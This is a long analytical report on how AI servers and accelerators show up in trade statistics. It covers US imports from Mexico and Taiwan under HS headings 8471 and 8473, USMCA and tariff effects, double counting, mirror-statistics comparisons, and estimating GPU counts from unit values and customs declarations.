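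Mexico's $80 billion also looks like a total for the whole heading, but one taken from Mexican export records. The Rio Times reports that Mexico exported $85.4 billion of goods under heading 8471 to all countries in 2025. S&P Global found that the United States took 93.9 percent of Mexico's server exports in the year to June 2026. Applying that share to $85.4 billion gives $80.2 billion.

If this is right, the contradiction comes from comparing a total for one code with country figures for a broader code. The Commerce Department figures include large amounts for other suppliers: $33.8 billion for Vietnam, $20.8 billion for Thailand and $10.8 billion for China, much of it presumably laptops and other equipment.

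The following table compares the US figures. Two of its sources cover 2026. *شحنة خوادم تساوي 1000 سيارة*, an Arabic translation of a Financial Times report by Smith and Murray (2026), gives figures for what it calls enterprise servers. El Economista's *México, primer exportador de equipo de cómputo a Estados Unidos* (2026) covers computer equipment, which is probably heading 8471 again.

| Period | Goods | US imports from all countries | From Mexico | From Taiwan |
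|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 8471.50 | $37 billion | – | – |
| 2024 | Servers, no code given | $61.8 billion | – | – |
| 2025 | 8471.50 | $165 billion | – | – |
| 2025 | Heading 8471, judging by the description | $251.0 billion | $89.9 billion | $85.5 billion |
| January–May 2026 | Enterprise servers, no code given | About $117 billion* | $46.9 billion | $53.5 billion |
| January–June 2026 | 8471.50 | $143.2 billion | – | – |
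| January–July 2026 | Computer equipment, probably heading 8471 | About $247 billion* | $90.8 billion | – |

*Calculated from Mexico's value and its reported share, which is 40 percent for servers and 36.8 percent for computer equipment.

Mexico and Taiwan supplied about 86 percent of enterprise server imports in early 2026. The split for 2025 is missing, but if they had the same share of the $165 billion imported under 8471.50 that year, other countries supplied about $24 billion. Official figures for general imports under 8471.50, by country, from the Census Bureau's public trade database could replace this rough guess.

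### When Mexico passed Taiwan

Mexico sold more enterprise servers to the United States than Taiwan did in May 2026, according to Smith and Murray, although Taiwan was still ahead for the year so far. The bank Banamex also dates the change to May, according to Mexico News Daily's *Mexico moves past Taiwan as the top AI server exporter*.

Patel and colleagues found that Mexico historically supplied 75 to 80 percent of US server imports, before Taiwan gained ground in 2023 and 2024. They suggested that most ordinary servers came from Mexico, while Taiwan supplied a larger share of those with GPUs. On that reading, Taiwan took the lead because AI servers became such a large part of the trade, and Mexico has since caught up by building them too. For computers as a whole, Mexico was already slightly ahead of Taiwan in 2025.

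Sources also disagree about the figures behind the May comparison. International Economic Law and Policy Blog's *Implications of Increasing Mexican Exports of AI Data Servers* (2026) dates Mexico's $46.9 billion to the first seven months of the year, but Channel Insider's *Taiwanese Server Makers Turn Mexico Into a Major US AI Hub* dates it to the first five. Five months is more plausible, because Banamex puts Mexico's total at $60.4 billion after six months.

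Banamex's figures, as Mexico News Daily reports them, are inconsistent. The newspaper puts US server imports from Taiwan at $72.2 billion in the first half of 2026, or 36 percent of the total, which implies a total of about $201 billion. It puts imports from Mexico at $60.4 billion, or 34.5 percent, which implies a total of only $175 billion. The $201 billion total is about right for all computers but far too high for servers. Taiwan's value and both percentages may therefore cover all computers under heading 8471, while Mexico's value covers only servers. If so, the two dollar figures do not show which country sold more servers to the United States.

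Mexican export records give a still higher figure. S&P Global reports that Mexico exported $82.9 billion of computer servers to all countries in the first half of 2026. At the 93.9 percent share, about $78 billion of that would have gone to the United States, well above Banamex's $60.4 billion. Part of the difference may come from related hardware. Smith and Murray report that servers and related hardware made up about a fifth of Mexico's $317 billion of exports from January to May, or roughly $63 billion, compared with $46.9 billion for enterprise servers sold to the United States.

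### Why assembly moved to Mexico

Taiwanese companies had already made simpler electronics for decades at factories in Ciudad Juárez, across the border from El Paso, Texas. A container unloaded at Los Angeles or Long Beach can reach Juárez in less than two days, according to the International Economic Law and Policy Blog. Trucks can carry finished racks from there to most of the United States, which helps because a rack can weigh more than two tonnes. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia also urged their suppliers to build servers in Mexico.

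The USMCA gives Mexican assembly a further advantage. Most manufactured goods must meet a test of origin to enter the United States duty-free under the agreement, and for many the test includes a minimum share of North American value. Servers under 8471.50 have no such minimum. Like the GB300 rack in ruling N359764, they count as *originating* goods if they arrive from Mexico. Patel and colleagues point out that the other two main codes, 8471.80 and 8473.30, receive the same treatment.

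Duty-free treatment became much more valuable on April 2, 2025, when President Trump announced tariffs that included a 32 percent rate on goods from Taiwan. The duty on a rack worth about $4 million would have been about $1.28 million if it came directly from Taiwan and nothing if it came from Mexico under the agreement. Patel and colleagues called this a loophole and expected manufacturers to send more boards and servers through Mexico.

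Few importers probably ever paid the 32 percent tariff. Within days, Trump cut most countries' rates to 10 percent for 90 days, and Waugh found that product exemptions have since shielded much of the AI-related trade. But companies choose factory sites years ahead, and a government can withdraw an exemption faster than it can leave a trade agreement. The USMCA may have mattered more as insurance against future tariffs than for the duty it saved.

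That insurance is now weaker because, according to Smith and Murray, Trump decided in July 2026 against a long-term extension of the agreement. Kun-Lin Yang, who runs Pegatron's Mexican business, told them that the uncertainty was a concern. Pegatron, which has five plants in Ciudad Juárez, has nonetheless bought land for another. Foxconn is building one of the world's largest AI server factories near Guadalajara, and Inventec, another Taiwanese manufacturer, plans to invest $450 million in Ciudad Juárez.

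Little of the hardware is made in Mexico. Fernando Alba, deputy economy minister of the state of Chihuahua, told Smith and Murray that local content could realistically reach 3 to 7 percent of a server's value, compared with 39 percent for cars. Mexico still has to import the accelerators and most other valuable parts, and many of them appear in trade records before the finished server does.

### Counting each machine once

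Suppose a manufacturer in Taiwan ships compute trays worth $100 to Mexico. A plant there adds $10 of parts and labor, then sends the finished rack to a data center in Texas. Taiwan records an export of $100 and Mexico an export of $110. Adding the two exports gives $210 for one rack worth $110.

The excess comes from the trays, whose $100 is counted in both exports. Counting only Taiwan's exports to the United States would give a total of zero, because the trays went to Mexico. Counting only imports at the last border the machine crosses before installation includes it once, at its full value. Here that is the US border, where the import is worth $110.

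The rule also works for numbers of accelerators. When the trays for a GB300 rack pass through a Mexican plant, Mexico imports 72 GPUs and exports 72, so its stock does not change. The United States imports 72 and keeps them. A count for a single country is therefore:

accelerators added = accelerators imported − accelerators exported

This assumes that the country makes none itself, and it includes machines still in a warehouse. If Mexico imports 100 trays in December and ships 80 of them in racks that month, the remaining 20 look like an addition to its stock until they ship in January.

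Subtracting exports matters for the United States too. Suppose a board worth $60 arrives from Taiwan and an American distributor sends it to Mexico, where a plant builds it into a rack worth $110. When the rack crosses into Texas, total US imports are $170, which counts the board twice. Subtracting the $60 export leaves $110. Such detours seem to happen. Horwich reports that Mexico is a major destination for American exports of AI-related goods, and that Waugh believes some of this trade comes from supply chains that cross the border several times.

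In the first half of 2026, Mexico imported $28.4 billion of servers from Taiwan and exported $82.9 billion of servers to all countries. If manufacturers had put all the Taiwanese servers and trays into machines for export, adding Taiwan's and Mexico's server exports would have counted $28.4 billion twice.

### The gap in the CSIS figures

According to CSIS, US imports of servers and GPUs from Mexico rose by $40 billion in 2025, while Mexico's imports of the same items from Taiwan rose by $24 billion. The final-border rule counts only the $40 billion. Adding the $24 billion would count the Taiwanese goods twice if they went into the machines Mexico shipped to the United States.

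That leaves $16 billion unexplained. Assembly in Mexico accounts for only a little of it. At Alba's 3 to 7 percent, local content in $40 billion of servers would be worth $1.2 billion to $2.8 billion. Power, cooling and cable parts come mainly from Southeast Asia and Taiwan, but Patel and colleagues put them at less than 8 percent of the cost of a GB200 rack's components. Even if they made up 8 percent of the $40 billion and none came from Taiwan, they would add only $3.2 billion, leaving at least $10 billion unexplained.

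Most of the remainder probably involves chips, or the prices that importers declare for them. CSIS estimates that semiconductors make up as much as 87 percent of the value of servers in facilities built for AI. There are several ways in which their value could appear in Mexico's exports without appearing in its imports of servers and GPUs from Taiwan:

- **Bare GPUs.** If the CSIS comparison covers only the computer codes, it misses packaged GPUs that enter Mexico under 8542.31 but includes them when they leave in a server.
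- **Nvidia's margin.** A GPU's declared value can rise inside Mexico when Nvidia resells it on a finished board, with no import to match the increase.
- **Parts from other countries.** Memory, processors and storage drives can come from South Korea, Malaysia, China or elsewhere.
- **Boards from the United States.** Boards that make the detour through an American distributor would enter Mexico as US goods in a comparison by shipping country, and would not count as imports from Taiwan.

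The increase may also include ordinary servers, which need few Taiwanese accelerators. This possibility affects an estimate of installed AI hardware more than the other explanations do. If $10 billion of the $40 billion were ordinary servers, dividing the full amount by the price of an AI rack would overcount the racks by a third.

A delay between import and export is less likely to explain the gap. When trade is growing, some trays that reach Mexico late in the year are not exported until the next. Part of the $24 billion would then still have been in Mexican factories at the end of 2025, which would make the unexplained part of the exports larger.

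More detailed Mexican import records could narrow down the possibilities. If bare GPUs account for the gap, Mexico's imports from Taiwan under 8542.31 should have risen sharply in 2025. If American boards account for it, the rise should appear in US exports to Mexico under 8473.30 and 8471.80. Nvidia's margin would be harder to detect because it raises the value of the goods without changing their quantity.

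### Early purchases and tariff changes

*Front-loading* means buying earlier than usual to avoid a tariff, a price increase or a shortage. It moves imports to earlier months but has much less effect on the total over a longer period.

An importer that needs $10 billion of servers a month and expects a tariff in month four might import $10 billion in month one, $15 billion in each of the next two months, and nothing in month four. The four-month total is still $40 billion. Annualizing month three would give $180 billion, but the importer needs only $120 billion a year. Month four would look like a collapse in demand, even though data centers had been installing servers at the same rate throughout.

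Opportimes reports that the prospect of tariffs and export controls encouraged buyers to purchase early in 2025. There were also other reasons to buy early in 2026. Discussing Taiwan's record exports in March, Tsai said that rising component costs had led manufacturers to bring purchases forward and that companies were building inventories faster before new product launches (Taipei Times, 2026). Higher prices also raise the value of exports without increasing the number of machines shipped.

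The monthly totals cannot show how much of a surge is front-loading, because a new generation of accelerators or the opening of several large data centers could also cause a rise. Front-loading should lead to a dip later, but in a market growing this fast, the dip may only be a few months of slower growth. A six- or twelve-month total is safer to use than a one-month total if it includes both the surge and what follows.

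Tariffs can also change the route accelerators take. If a manufacturer moves rack assembly from Taiwan to Mexico, Taiwan's exports to the United States fall and its exports to Mexico rise, while the number of accelerators that reach American data centers may stay the same. The racks may also arrive some weeks later because the Mexican plant has to assemble and test them. A fall in Taiwan's exports to the United States therefore means little until an analyst has checked US imports from Mexico.

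### Racks built in the United States

Racks built in American factories don't appear in US server imports. Patel and colleagues found in 2025 that Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron all had capacity to build them in the United States, and that Supermicro did most of its assembly there. But Nvidia's boards came from plants in Taiwan and Mexico, so the American factories had to import them, under subheading 8473.30 or 8471.80.

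CSIS estimates that servers made up about 72 percent of the value of US GPU imports in 2025. An estimate that used only code 8471.50 would miss the other products, which made up more than a quarter of the value.

Using all three codes captures the boards but only partly solves the problem, because the total still depends on where the racks are assembled. Suppose a rack is worth $4 million and its boards $3 million. If the company moves assembly from Mexico to Texas, imports under 8471.50 fall by $4 million per rack and imports of boards rise by $3 million. The total falls by a quarter, even though the same number of GPUs arrives. The GPUs also appear in the statistics earlier, because the boards clear customs before assembly, while a rack from Mexico clears customs after it.

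A move to American assembly can therefore look like a drop in demand for AI servers. Comparing the codes by country can help distinguish the two. If server imports from Mexico fall while board imports from Taiwan rise, the assembly work has probably moved. If both fall, the cause is more likely a real slowdown or a dip after front-loading.

The tariffs of April 2025 gave manufacturers a reason to keep assembly out of the United States. A Taiwanese board shipped directly to Texas would have incurred the new duty, while a rack containing the same board could enter from Mexico duty-free. DIGITIMES expected American assembly to shrink as a result, but Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron were expanding in both the United States and Mexico.

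Chip production in the United States would complicate the figures further. TSMC is investing heavily in Arizona and may eventually supply some of the chips for servers assembled in Mexico. A GPU made and packaged in Arizona, then mounted on a board in Mexico, would first appear as a US export and later as part of an imported rack. If American plants also made the board and the rack, the GPU could reach a data center in Texas without appearing in any country's trade figures.

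## Comparing the exporter's and the importer's records

Some monthly totals disagree because reports quote different codes, and others because the official records themselves differ. A shipment from Taiwan to the United States produces a Taiwanese export declaration and a US import entry, which can record different values, codes, dates and countries. Statisticians call such paired figures *mirror statistics*. Comparing them is one of the few ways to check trade data without seeing company paperwork.

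### How the comparison works

An analyst chooses two countries, a product code and a month, then subtracts one record from the other:

gap = value recorded by the importing country − value recorded by the exporting country

A positive gap means the importing country recorded more. The analyst calculates the gap for each code, then for all the codes combined.

Suppose Taiwanese exporters declare $100 million of baseboards as computer units (8471.80), and the American importers declare the same boards as computer parts (8473.30). The gap, imports minus exports, is −$100 million under 8471.80 and +$100 million under 8473.30, but zero when the two codes are pooled. If the boards had never reached the United States, the gap would still be −$100 million under 8471.80 but zero under 8473.30, so the pooled gap would also be −$100 million. Pooling therefore helps to show whether the two sets of records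 disagree about codes or about what arrived.

### Why honest records differ

Many countries include freight and insurance in their import figures, but the US customs value excludes them, so it is the right series to compare with Taiwan's exports. The customs value can still exceed the price on the exporter's invoice. For example, the importer has to add the value of any tools or engineering work that an American buyer gives the foreign manufacturer to the declared price. The US Census Bureau subtracts these additions only when importers report them separately.

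Goods also take time to arrive. A server that leaves Taiwan by sea in late July may not clear US customs until August or September. When trade is growing, this delay keeps the importer's figure below the exporter's. If trade grows 10 percent a month and everything takes a month to arrive, imports will be about 9 percent below exports every month, even though no goods are missing.

If a code's total would reveal one company's worldwide transactions, the Census Bureau may keep them confidential by publishing the trade under a combined code, so that none of it appears under the original code. Companies also often fail to report goods they export from US foreign trade zones, so Mexico's records could show more American boards sent to Mexico than US records do.

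Finally, the two records may name different partner countries, because exporters report a destination and US importers report an origin. If a Taiwanese company sends servers to a distributor in Singapore, which then sells them to an American customer, Taiwan may record an export to Singapore, and the United States may record an import from Taiwan.

### From measurement error to evidence of evasion

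Researchers generally treated mirror gaps as measurement error until Fisman and Wei (2003), in *Tax Rates and Tax Evasion*, used them to study under-declared imports. They compared Hong Kong's reported exports to China in 1998 with China's reported imports from Hong Kong, using a main sample of 1,663 products classified by six-digit codes. They measured the gap as the logarithm of exports minus the logarithm of imports, so a larger gap meant that more of the exported value was missing from China's import records.

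Fisman and Wei tested whether the gap between the two records varied with the tax on each product, counting both the tariff and value-added tax, because a gap alone would have proved little. The gap was 3 percent larger for each additional percentage point of tax. It was also larger where similar products had lower taxes, which suggests that importers were declaring highly taxed goods as similar goods with lower taxes. Fisman and Wei found strong evidence of this mislabeling but limited evidence that importers understated prices. After accounting for mislabeling, they found no sign that importers understated total quantities.

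In 1996, for example, Chinese tax rates on closely related types of furniture differed by an average of 20 percentage points, and the gap between the exporter's and the importer's records was 64 percent higher for the types with the highest rates than for those with the lowest. China made the rates uniform in 1997, and that 64 percent difference shrank to about 3 percent.

The study also had a problem with misrecorded countries. For the average product, China recorded more imports from Hong Kong than Hong Kong recorded in direct exports to China, apparently because Chinese officials had counted some goods from elsewhere as Hong Kong's. Taiwan did not allow direct trade with China, so its exporters often named Hong Kong as the destination, and someone might change the shipping labels on the way. Fisman and Wei argued that such confusion should not depend on a product's tax rate, so it could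 not explain their result.

The same approach could test whether a US tariff on servers led to misdeclaration. If importers started declaring servers under codes the tariff didn't cover, the pooled gap between US and Taiwanese records should become more negative once the tariff took effect. A gap that existed before the tariff would need another explanation. An unexplained gap may also mean that someone diverted the goods to another country.

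### The United States and Taiwan in July 2025

De Soyres and colleagues compared US and Taiwanese records for the three codes. The monthly data are in the Federal Reserve's *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom, Accessible Data* (2026). For July 2025, the two countries recorded similar totals but divided them differently among the codes.

| Code | US imports from Taiwan | Taiwan's exports to the US | Gap |
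|---|---|---|---|
| 8471.50 (processing units) | $8.94 billion | $3.86 billion | +$5.08 billion |
| 8471.80 (other computer units) | $1.02 billion | $4.63 billion | −$3.61 billion |
| 8473.30 (computer parts) | $2.96 billion | $4.79 billion | −$1.83 billion |
| All three | $12.92 billion | $13.28 billion | −$0.36 billion |

The United States put 69 percent of the trade under 8471.50, while Taiwan put 29 percent there and recorded more under each of the other two codes. If the totals cover the same goods, at least $5 billion of them were recorded under different codes in the two countries.

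An estimate from 8471.50 alone would depend heavily on whose records the analyst used. At the illustrative price of $4 million for a rack with 72 GPUs, the US figure is equivalent to about 2,235 racks, or 161,000 GPUs, and the Taiwanese figure to about 965 racks, or 69,000 GPUs. From June to July, trade under 8471.50 rose 33 percent in US records but fell 22 percent in Taiwan's.

Pooling the codes reduces the difference in July to less than 3 percent, and both countries' totals rose from June.

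### How well the totals match in other months

The July match is unusually close. In January 2025, the United States recorded $5.13 billion under the three codes and Taiwan recorded $3.71 billion. In February, the United States recorded $5.27 billion and Taiwan $7.32 billion. Shipping delays probably explain much of the difference, since the US total for the two months combined is only 6 percent below Taiwan's.

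Adding up the Federal Reserve data over longer periods gives a better test. Each pair in the table below lists the US import figure first and Taiwan's export figure second, in billions of dollars.

| Period | 8471.50 | 8471.80 | 8473.30 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 7.6 / 7.3 | 2.7 / 10.1 | 13.7 / 6.3 | 24.0 / 23.7 |
| 2024 | 15.9 / 15.9 | 6.7 / 31.8 | 25.0 / 6.8 | 47.6 / 54.5 |
| January–July 2025 | 27.6 / 19.1 | 8.8 / 32.7 | 23.0 / 9.6 | 59.4 / 61.5 |

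In 2023 and 2024, the two countries' figures for processing units almost matched. Their figures for the other two codes differed, with Taiwan recording far more under 8471.80 and the United States far more under 8473.30. Baseboards could easily cause this, since either code could plausibly apply to them.

The large difference under 8471.50 did not appear until May 2025 and was widest in July. Taiwan's exports under 8473.30 also jumped that month, from $1.00 billion to $4.79 billion, while US imports under the same code fell slightly. Taiwanese exporters may have started declaring some AI products as computer parts while American importers declared them as processing units. A correction based on the 2024 pattern would therefore have been wrong by mid-2025.

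Pooling didn't close every gap. From December 2023 to April 2024, Taiwan recorded $21.9 billion of exports to the United States under the three codes, but the United States recorded only $13.1 billion of imports. A delay between export and import can't explain this, because US imports did not make up the difference later; from May 2024 to July 2025, the two totals were within 3 percent of each other.

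Nearly all of the missing $8.8 billion was under codes 8471.80 and 8473.30, so it probably consisted of boards and parts. Some may have gone to Mexican factories even though the exporter named the United States as the destination. But Mexico imported only about $6.1 billion from all countries under the three codes in those five months, too little to account for the whole gap. American importers may have used a code outside the three, in which case an estimate based on US imports would have missed the goods.

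The Federal Reserve series ends in July 2025, when trade was much smaller than in 2026. Anyone using more recent data should repeat the comparison over several consecutive months, because the codes companies use can change quickly.

### Which country a rack comes from

Pooling codes does not fix mismatches in the country recorded. U.S. Customs and Border Protection ruled in N359764 that a rack assembled in Mexico from Taiwanese compute trays comes from Taiwan for special tariff purposes. Taiwan would record the trays as exports to Mexico, and Mexico would record the rack as an export to the United States. The United States might record the rack as an import from either Taiwan or Mexico.

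The Census Bureau credits imports to their country of origin and uses the country of shipment only when the origin cannot be determined. The Foreign Trade Regulations, which govern the statistics, also cover goods made from imported materials. According to UW Research's *Country of Origin*, a University of Washington page, these materials must undergo a change of tariff code that indicates "substantial transformation under the applicable rule of origin for the good".

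The difficulty is deciding which rule applies. The Congressional Research Service's *International Trade* (2015) notes that no single US trade law defines country of origin for all purposes. Under the regulation in eCFR's *Country of Origin Marking*, the general test for labeling is substantial transformation, but separate rules, based partly on changes in tariff code, determine whether a product is Mexican, Canadian or American.

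The two tests can assign different countries of origin to the same product. Brenner's *Navigating Rules of Origin in the New Trade Environment* describes an electric motor assembled in Mexico from Chinese subassemblies. The parts changed tariff code when they became a motor, so its label had to name Mexico. But assembly did not substantially transform them, so the motor still counted as Chinese for special tariffs.

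A server built in Mexico from Taiwanese boards could be in the same position, because the boards are classified as parts or units when they enter and as a processing unit when they leave. This is less likely for the GB300 rack, because its trays and the finished rack share a code. Origin also depends on how much work the factory does. A Mexican plant that mounts GPUs on boards and then builds the server has a better claim to Mexican origin than one that installs finished trays in a cabinet.

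USITC's *What is meant by country in merchandise trade statistics?* supports recording the GB300 rack as Taiwanese. It explains that further processing in another country does not necessarily change a product's origin, as with German paper cut to size in France. However, the statistics depend on what the importer enters on the form. U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *Supporting Statement Entry Summary* (2025) includes an instruction for products that must be marked with two countries, but that does not settle what to enter when a product has one country of origin for its label and another for its tariff.

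The country that importers name as the origin could greatly affect the split between Mexico and Taiwan in US statistics. Suppose Taiwan ships $8 billion of servers directly to the United States in a month and Mexico ships $7 billion, including $5 billion of racks built from Taiwanese trays. If importers name Mexico as the origin of the racks, US statistics show $8 billion from Taiwan and $7 billion from Mexico. If they name Taiwan, the figures are $13 billion and $2 billion.

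The US total is $15 billion either way, so an estimate of accelerators arriving in the United States would not change. But an analyst tracing Taiwanese hardware might add Taiwan's exports to Mexico to US imports from Taiwan. If US statistics already credited the racks to Taiwan, that would count their accelerators twice. The split also matters for estimating how much assembly has moved to Mexico, or how much trade a change to the USMCA would affect.

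Mirror statistics offer a clue to how importers declare origin. If importers declared Taiwan as the origin of many racks shipped from Mexico, US imports from Mexico should be well below Mexico's recorded exports to the United States, and US imports from Taiwan should exceed Taiwan's recorded exports to the United States. For 2025, US records instead show more computers arriving from Mexico ($89.9 billion) than Mexican records imply (about $80.2 billion). In the first seven months of that year, US imports from Taiwan under the three codes were also slightly lower than Taiwan's exports.

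Importers therefore probably reported most Mexican-built servers as Mexican in 2025. The evidence is rough because the Mexican figure relies on an export share from a later period. After the March 2026 ruling, importers may have started reporting these servers as Taiwanese. US statistics would then show a shift from Mexico to Taiwan even if every factory kept making the same racks.

### What a match can establish

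When two countries record nearly the same value over several months, neither is likely to have missed or double-counted a large part of the trade. This is useful evidence that the goods left one country and reached the other. The evidence is strongest when the records are independent, but some are not. For example, the United States uses Canada's import statistics as its own figures for most exports to Canada, so those two series agree automatically.

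Even separate declarations may rely on the same invoice. If the seller understates the price of a server or describes an AI server as an ordinary one, the exporter and importer may both repeat the error. The records would then match, but the estimated number of accelerators would still be too low.

Errors in opposite directions can also cancel out. Part of the extra $5 billion that the United States recorded under 8471.50 in July 2025 could have been Mexican racks credited to Taiwan. If Taiwanese boards of similar value were declared as exports to the United States but went somewhere else, the totals would still agree. Mexico imported $4.1 billion under the three codes in June, enough for such racks to make up a substantial part of the difference, though a simpler explanation is that Taiwan and the United States classified the same goods under different codes.

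The roughly $13 billion that both countries recorded in July 2025 could represent many AI racks, or fewer racks and more ordinary servers and graphics cards. To tell which, an analyst needs to know what each item cost.

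## Unit values: inferring accelerators from price per item

A *unit value* is the customs value of the goods under a code divided by their recorded quantity, which gives a rough average price. AI servers cost many times more than ordinary ones, so a rise in the unit value of imported servers may mean that AI servers make up a larger share of those imports.

Analysts use unit values for many products. For example, the trade data firm Panjiva found in *Desktops Make a Comeback as Laptops Head Upmarket* that US laptop imports fell 10.1 percent in a year while their average unit value rose 7.6 percent. For accelerators, analysts want to go further and work out how many of the items contained them.

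### A formula for two kinds of server

Suppose that every item under a code is either an AI server or an ordinary one, and that *s* is the share of items that are AI servers. Then:

mean = s × AI price + (1 − s) × ordinary price

Solving for *s* gives:

s = (mean − ordinary price) / (AI price − ordinary price)

If an ordinary server costs $10,000, an eight-GPU server costs $280,000 and the mean price per item is $60,000, then *s*, the share of items that are eight-GPU servers, is 50,000 / 270,000, or 18.5 percent. These servers make up 86 percent of the value, and every 1,000 items contain about 1,480 GPUs.

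If the AI goods are instead 72-GPU racks at $3 million each, the same average price implies that 1.7 percent of the items are racks, with about 1,200 GPUs per 1,000 items. A mixture of racks and eight-GPU servers would give a number in between, so the average price alone does not determine the number of GPUs.

The formula can also be written for a total:

accelerators = (total value − items × ordinary price) / extra price per accelerator

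The extra price per accelerator is the AI machine's price minus the ordinary machine's price, divided by the number of accelerators in the AI machine. It is $33,750 for the eight-GPU server and about $41,500 for the rack. In the example, 1,000 items are worth $60 million. Subtracting $10 million leaves $50 million, and dividing that by one of these extra prices gives an estimate of the number of accelerators.

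In this form, the quantity only determines how much value to subtract for ordinary servers. An error in the quantity matters little when racks dominate the trade, but it matters a lot when the average price per item is close to the price of an ordinary server.

### Checking the assumed prices

Epoch AI, a research group that estimates accelerator sales, has collected prices from news reports and analysts. The $280,000 matches a reported price of 2 million yuan for a server with eight H800s, the version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China. But by 2025, the research firm SemiAnalysis put the cost of an H100 server at $190,000 for the largest cloud companies.

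Rack prices vary too. The bank HSBC estimated $2.6 million for a GB200 NVL72 and $3 million for a GB300 NVL72, while SemiAnalysis put the GB200 system at $3.2 million to $3.5 million. Apple reportedly paid $3.7 million to $4 million for each GB300 rack. The $10,000 price for an ordinary server is an assumption.

The table below keeps the mean at $60,000 and the ordinary price at $10,000, and changes only the AI product.

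| AI product | Price | AI share of items | AI share of value | GPUs per 1,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight-GPU H100 server, large buyers, 2025 | $190,000 | 27.8% | 88% | 2,220 |
| Eight-GPU H800 server, 2023 | $280,000 | 18.5% | 86% | 1,480 |
| GB200 NVL72, HSBC estimate | $2.6 million | 1.9% | 84% | 1,390 |
| GB300 NVL72, HSBC estimate | $3 million | 1.7% | 84% | 1,200 |
| GB300 NVL72, top of Apple's reported range | $4 million | 1.3% | 84% | 900 |

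The AI share of value barely changes, but the number of GPUs varies by a factor of about 2.5. Unit values are therefore much better for estimating the share of spending that went to AI servers than the number of accelerators bought.

Changing the ordinary price has a smaller effect in this example. With $3 million racks, raising the ordinary price to $15,000 reduces the estimate from about 1,200 GPUs to 1,085. The effect is larger when there are few AI servers. If a shipment contains no AI servers and the price of ordinary servers rises from $10,000 to $12,000, an analyst who still assumes $10,000 and eight-GPU servers will infer 59 nonexistent GPUs per 1,000 items.

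A change of product can also sharply raise the average value per item. When a buyer switches from eight-GPU servers at $280,000 to 72-GPU racks at $3 million, the value per item rises more than tenfold, but the price per GPU rises only 19 percent, from $35,000 to about $41,700.

Breaking the data down by country and customs district can help identify the kinds of machines being traded. If the mean price per item in one district is $2 million, most of the value there must be in racks or other very expensive machines, because no mixture of ordinary and eight-GPU servers could average that much.

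### What the quantity field counts

The United States measures exports of processing units under 8471.50 by number, according to Base's *Schedule B 8471.50.01.50*, a page on a website that compiles customs data. If imports use the same unit, a complete GB300 rack should count as one item.

If the compute trays from a rack with 18 of them arrived by themselves, they would probably count as 18 items. The notes in USITC's *Chapter 84 Nuclear Reactors, Boilers, Machinery and Mechanical Appliances; Parts Thereof* place separately presented computer units in heading 8471. But another note puts components that work together under the code for the whole machine, so a rack that arrives in several crates could count as one item or many. The notes require importers to count wind turbine blades individually rather than in sets, but they contain no such rule for servers.

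The average price per item depends on whether racks or their trays are counted as items. Suppose a country imports 10,000 ordinary servers at $10,000 each and 100 racks at $3 million each. The total is $400 million for 10,100 items, or about $39,600 per item. If the racks arrive as 1,800 trays worth the same total, the average falls to about $33,900, even though the shipment still contains 7,200 GPUs. An analyst might mistake this for a decline in the AI share of imports.

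The resulting error in the GPU count is smaller because the quantity affects only the amount subtracted for ordinary servers. Applying the rack price to the tray shipment gives about 6,800 GPUs, which is 6 percent too few.

Accelerator counts are harder to infer from unit values for computer parts. TariffLens' *8473.30.20.00* (2026), a page from a commercial tariff database, gives the unit of quantity for that tariff line as "number". The line covers parts of circuit boards, including face plates and lock latches. At the six-digit level, a latch and a baseboard with eight GPUs may therefore each add one to the quantity under 8473.30. Complete boards also carry different numbers of GPUs. The Nvidia mining boards in the U.S. Court of International Trade (2026) case had one each.

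Older data may lack quantities because some US codes used to have the unit "X", which meant that importers did not have to report a quantity. According to V. Alexander's *CBP Releases Harmonized System Update HSU 1820* (2019), a notice from a customs broker, the government replaced "X" with real units in January 2019 for goods that incurred duty and in January 2020 for duty-free goods. It did so mainly because officials needed unit values to calculate duty refunds on goods that importers later exported. For any computer part that had the unit "X", a series of unit values can't start before 2020.

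The units for computers and their parts did not change in 2026. The changes USITC listed for January and February added a count to the weight already reported for some engine, furniture and lighting parts, and a weight to the count already reported for transformers. Neither that list nor USITC's *List of Committee Changes for July 1 2026* changed anything under headings 8471 or 8473.

If importers had to report the number of accelerators in each machine, the two-type formula would be unnecessary. The July list already requires similar details for other goods. Importers of solar panels must report the panels' total power in watts, and importers of silicomanganese, an alloy used in steelmaking, must report the weight of the manganese as well as the total weight.

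### When to use value per kilogram

Weight is useful when the quantity is missing or when importers count the same equipment differently. If one importer declares a complete rack as a single item and another declares the trays, switches and cabinet of an identical rack separately, the counts differ but the total weight is about the same.

Weight is especially useful for computer parts because latches and face plates are cheap for their weight, while an accelerator board can be worth thousands of dollars per kilogram. A thousand latches have a large effect on the average value per item but hardly any on the average value per kilogram.

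For complete machines, price per kilogram distinguishes AI servers from ordinary ones less clearly than price per item does. For example, a 25-kilogram ordinary server at $10,000 would be worth $400 per kilogram, and a two-tonne AI rack at $3 million would be worth $1,500 per kilogram. The rack costs 300 times as much per item but less than four times as much per kilogram, so a modest error in either assumed weight could change the estimate considerably.

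The two-type formula also works with prices per kilogram, but *s* is then the AI share of the weight. With the figures above, a mean of $950 per kilogram would imply that racks made up half the weight. Packaging adds to the recorded shipping weight and so lowers the value per kilogram. In the United States, the method also leaves out servers trucked in from Mexico, because they have no recorded weight.

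### What the declared value includes

The conversion also assumes that the customs value covers the whole machine. That may not be the case when the buyer supplies the chips.

Suppose a cloud company buys 72 GPUs for $2.5 million and sends them to a plant in Mexico, which builds them into a rack and invoices the company $500,000 for the other parts and the assembly. US customs law calls the GPUs an *assist*, meaning something the buyer gives the manufacturer free or at a reduced price to make the goods. The importer must add their value to the invoice price, so the correct customs value of the rack is $3 million.

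If the importer leaves out the assist, the formula gives about 12 GPUs instead of 72. Officials have less reason to look for this mistake because servers are normally duty-free, so the government usually loses no revenue from it. Even a correctly declared assist could be missing from the published figures if the Census Bureau subtracts it, as it does with separately reported tools and engineering work.

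Many Nvidia systems should not have this problem, because Nvidia sells the boards to the contract manufacturer, which includes their cost in its price for the finished rack.

Google's TPUs are a more likely case. Google buys them from Broadcom, a chip company that oversees their production, and could supply them to whoever builds the servers. An assist that the importer bought from an unrelated company normally enters the customs value at the price the importer paid. A TPU server's value would then include Google's payment to Broadcom but no profit for Google, and an analyst who divided that value by the price of an Nvidia chip could get the number of chips badly wrong.

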